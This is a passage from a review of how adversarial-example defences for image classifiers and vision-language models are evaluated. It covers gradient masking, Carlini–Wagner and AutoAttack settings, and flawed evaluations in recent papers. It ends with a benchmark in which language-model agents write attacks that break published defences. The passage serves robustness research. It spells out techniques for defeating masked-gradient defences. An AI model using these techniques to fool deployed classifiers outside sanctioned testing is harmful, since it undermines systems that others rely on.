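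Library developers often rewrote the attacks for their own software, and Cinà and colleagues complain that they frequently didn't check the new version against the original code. Some of the library attacks they tested crashed on certain starting points or mishandled the numbering of labels. The weaknesses that AttackBench measured are worse because they produce no error message, so a tester can mistake a vulnerable network for a robust one. Such mistakes could soon matter outside research, because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certificate based on a flawed attack may be invalid.

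The best-known case of standard attacks run wrongly is DeepSec, a platform for comparing many attacks and defences under uniform conditions. Carlini (2019) criticised it in *A critique of the DeepSec platform for security analysis of deep learning models*. He found that its attack and defence code made the methods look much less effective than they were. DeepSec also tested each defence with adversarial examples made on an undefended network, so no attack was adapted to the defence.

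Carlini's other objection was that DeepSec scored each defence by its average result over all the attacks. If three attacks fool a network on 10%, 10% and 100% of images, the average is 40% and the network looks 60% robust, even though an attacker could fool it every time by using the third attack. A defence should instead be scored, image by image, on whichever attack works best.

### Why no fixed attack is enough

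In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, another name for gradient masking. The three researchers fully broke six of these and partly broke the seventh.

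The method of attack depended on how each defence disrupted the gradient. Some defences put the image through a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. For these, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the network's output but leaves it out when computing the gradient. This works because a rounded image is close to the original, so the gradient at one approximates the gradient at the other.

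Other defences make random choices, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many runs, much as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector.

The remaining defences pass the image through a long computation, for example an optimisation loop, before classifying it, and this makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching over variables that produce the loop's output directly. The tanh change of variables in the L2 attack is a simple case of this.

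Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a masked gradient. One is that an attack with no size limit fails on some images, when it should succeed on all of them because it can change the picture into anything. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack has no size limit, so if it fails on 30% of images, the search has broken down on those images, and it would be a mistake to report the result as 30% robustness.

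A larger group, including Carlini, Athalye and Papernot, turned this experience into a guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) summarise the guide's recommendations in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Defenders should state what the attacker wants, knows and may change. They should also attack their own defence with methods optimised against it, both with and without access to the network's internals. If a defence holds only against attackers without that access, it may just be hiding its gradients.

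The guide's advice on tuning probably catches more mistakes. Too few iterations, an unsuitable step size or the wrong loss can each make a defence look stronger than it is. Settings that worked on an undefended network may be wrong for a defended one. For the L2 attack, this means checking that more steps, more values of c and a different step size no longer produce smaller changes to the input.

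By 2020 many defenders had accepted that they needed adaptive attacks, but the ones they ran were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively.

A defender can study any attack that is fixed in advance and may defeat it without removing the adversarial examples, as the blur defence did. A fixed loss also can't include conditions that a future defence will impose, such as getting past a new detector.

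Few defences have survived this kind of testing, and those that have survived have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* names two: adversarial training, which scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Smoothing comes with a proof that changes below a certain size will not alter the result, but that limit is typically too small to cover all the changes a person cannot see.

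### AutoAttack and its debt to the margin loss

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a cheaper first check in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, list the four:

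- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- APGD-DLR is the same method with a loss based on logits.
- FAB searches for the smallest successful change, as the Carlini–Wagner attacks do.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

The last attack is there partly as insurance, since a masked gradient doesn't affect it. The logit-based loss in the second, called the difference of logits ratio, descends from the margin loss. With z_y for the correct label's logit, it is:

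loss = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The attacker tries to raise this loss. Its numerator is the difference used in the untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss, and it changes sign when the label changes. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the margin grows from 2 to 200, but the ratio is still −0.5. The L2 attack handles such rescaling by searching for a new c. AutoAttack is meant to run without tuning, so Croce and Hein built the correction into the loss. The ratio needs at least three classes, whereas the margin loss works with two.

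Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack soon replaced single attacks as the usual test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then built RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks that uses AutoAttack as its standard check.

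RobustBench is itself a fixed test, and its organisers excluded networks that make random choices, have mostly zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclusions roughly match the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues had described. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks in RobustBench as variants of adversarial training. AutoAttack is a reasonable standard for these networks, because they are not designed to hide the gradient. For other networks, a good AutoAttack score has the same weakness as a good Carlini–Wagner score had in 2017.

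### The Carlini–Wagner attack in recent papers

The attack still appears in new papers, but its name now covers several procedures, and some of the settings differ greatly from the original ones.

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) ran the L2 attack for 10 steps at each of at most 11 values of c, for a maximum of 110 steps per image. Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000 steps per value of c, and the default in Carlini's code is 90,000 per image. Chen and Zhao ran their projected gradient descent attacks for 50 steps.

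Ten steps of size 0.01 move the variable w by about 0.1. If the code uses the tanh change of variables and restarts for each c, a mid-grey pixel can change by about 13 grey levels, while a black pixel stays practically black. Two of Chen and Zhao's four datasets consist of MNIST digits, which are mostly black and white.

Chen and Zhao also treat the number of values of c the attack tries as its strength. In a full search, trying more values mainly makes the changes to the input smaller. In their tests, it made the attack succeed more often against the weaker models, which is a sign that the search had not finished. This is presumably because the search starts with a small c and needs several tries to reach one that works.

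The choice of target matters even more. In one task, the network reads five digits in an image and a second module adds them. The images contain only certain combinations of digits, chosen so that any two with different sums differ in all five positions. The robust model can therefore correct up to two misread digits, like an error-correcting code. In the main experiments, the attacker tries to change only one digit.

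Under the Carlini–Wagner attack the robust model stayed close to 100% accurate, as its design predicts when the attacker changes one digit and leaves the others readable. Running the attack for 10,000 steps might not change that. An adaptive attacker would target the sum, whose score has a gradient because it varies smoothly with the digit probabilities. Chen and Zhao did run a more informative test of the defence than the Carlini–Wagner attack, using projected gradient descent against several digits at once. The model's advantage tended to shrink once the attack covered more digits than the model can correct.

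Takahashi and colleagues made better use of the L2 attack, testing whether differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another to suppress noise, makes an image classifier easier to fool. They trained transformers with 1 to 12 layers of it. Since the attack succeeded on every image, they compared the networks by how large its changes had to be. Deeper networks needed larger changes.

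The attacks with a fixed L∞ budget, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, gave compatible results. They succeeded less often on deeper networks when the budget was one grey level, and almost always when it was four. But Takahashi and colleagues don't report how many steps they ran the L2 attack for. Deeper networks may be harder to search, so part of the increase in distance could come from stopping the search too early. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the distances stay the same would show whether this happened.

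Nafi and colleagues combine the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine others. Their system runs all ten, takes a weighted average of the resulting images, and feeds that average into another round. Training adjusts the weights so that the final image fools the network while still looking like the original. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs for 100 steps with c fixed at 10. Nafi and colleagues call c the "confidence parameter", which is Carlini and Wagner's name for κ, so a reader copying the settings could easily swap the two.

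The combination succeeded on 99.77% of images against one defended network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. This doesn't contradict the network's place in RobustBench, because Nafi and colleagues constrain visual similarity instead of L∞ or L2 distance.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest caption. The comparison gives one score per class, so the margin loss works unchanged.

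*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces a defence that adjusts CLIP's image and text representations to each other for every input. The paper tests the defence against a fixed-budget attack that uses the margin loss and can change each pixel value by at most one grey level, which it calls the Carlini–Wagner attack. The defence did better than every rival on all eight datasets tested, and beat the strongest rival by an average of ten points.

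The paper's other tests are more informative. The defence classifies several random views of each image, so a single gradient can mislead the attacker. The researchers therefore also averaged the gradient over four random draws per step, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. The defence kept 73.1% accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and 28.7% on DTD, a set of textures. The researchers conclude that masked gradients do not explain the gain.

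Their experiment with restarts gives reason for doubt. On photographs of pets, accuracy was 90.8% without an attack, 85.2% under one run of 100 steps, and 54.9% under eight runs. On the textures it fell from 57.6% to 37.8%. More restarts can only help an attacker, but a drop of 30 points is very large. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost only about four points when the attack went from one run to 20 longer ones.

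One run therefore badly overstates how well this defence works, and the paper's main comparisons use only one. The defence still did better after eight runs than its closest trained rival did after one, so some of the gain may be real. But its accuracy fell with every increase in the number of runs, so 54.9% is best read as an upper limit. A stronger test would combine many restarts with averaged gradients and the margin loss.

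Models that answer in free text are rarely tested even this much. Fox and colleagues attacked the images given to LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about pictures. They describe the Carlini–Wagner attacks as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient sign method, but ran only projected gradient descent, which they call the standard. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA before the attack but lost less accuracy under it. Because they tested only one attack, others might rank the two models' robustness differently.

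None of these five papers reports results for the elastic net attack. The margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attacks is now widely used. Testing with L1 attacks such as the elastic net remains a speciality, and newer tools exist for it.

As with any attack, a Carlini–Wagner success proves that the network can be fooled, however crude the settings were, but a failure doesn't prove that the network is robust. If the attack succeeds on every image and running it for more steps doesn't find smaller changes, the sizes of those changes also give a fair comparison between networks without special defences.

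### Agents that break defences

If every defence needs its own attack, the number of people who can write one limits how many defences are properly tested. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write these attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must produce images that fool the defended classifier. Scoring is simple, because running the classifier on those images shows whether the attack worked.

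To build the benchmark, researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the defences from only 46 of those papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 more implementations from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The ideas behind the two sets are similar, so much of the real defences' extra difficulty seems to come from their research code, which is often badly documented and hard to modify. When Carlini and colleagues gave the agents a paper describing a successful attack on the defence, the success rate did not rise significantly.

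Those agents used models that are now well over a year old, so 21% is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Some of the implementations are also simplified or use poor settings, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating a successful attack on one of them as a refutation of the published defence.

A better agent would still face the problem that stopped the researchers. They could not get most of the 211 defences to run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. Nobody can run an adaptive test on those defences, manually or automatically, until someone repairs the code.
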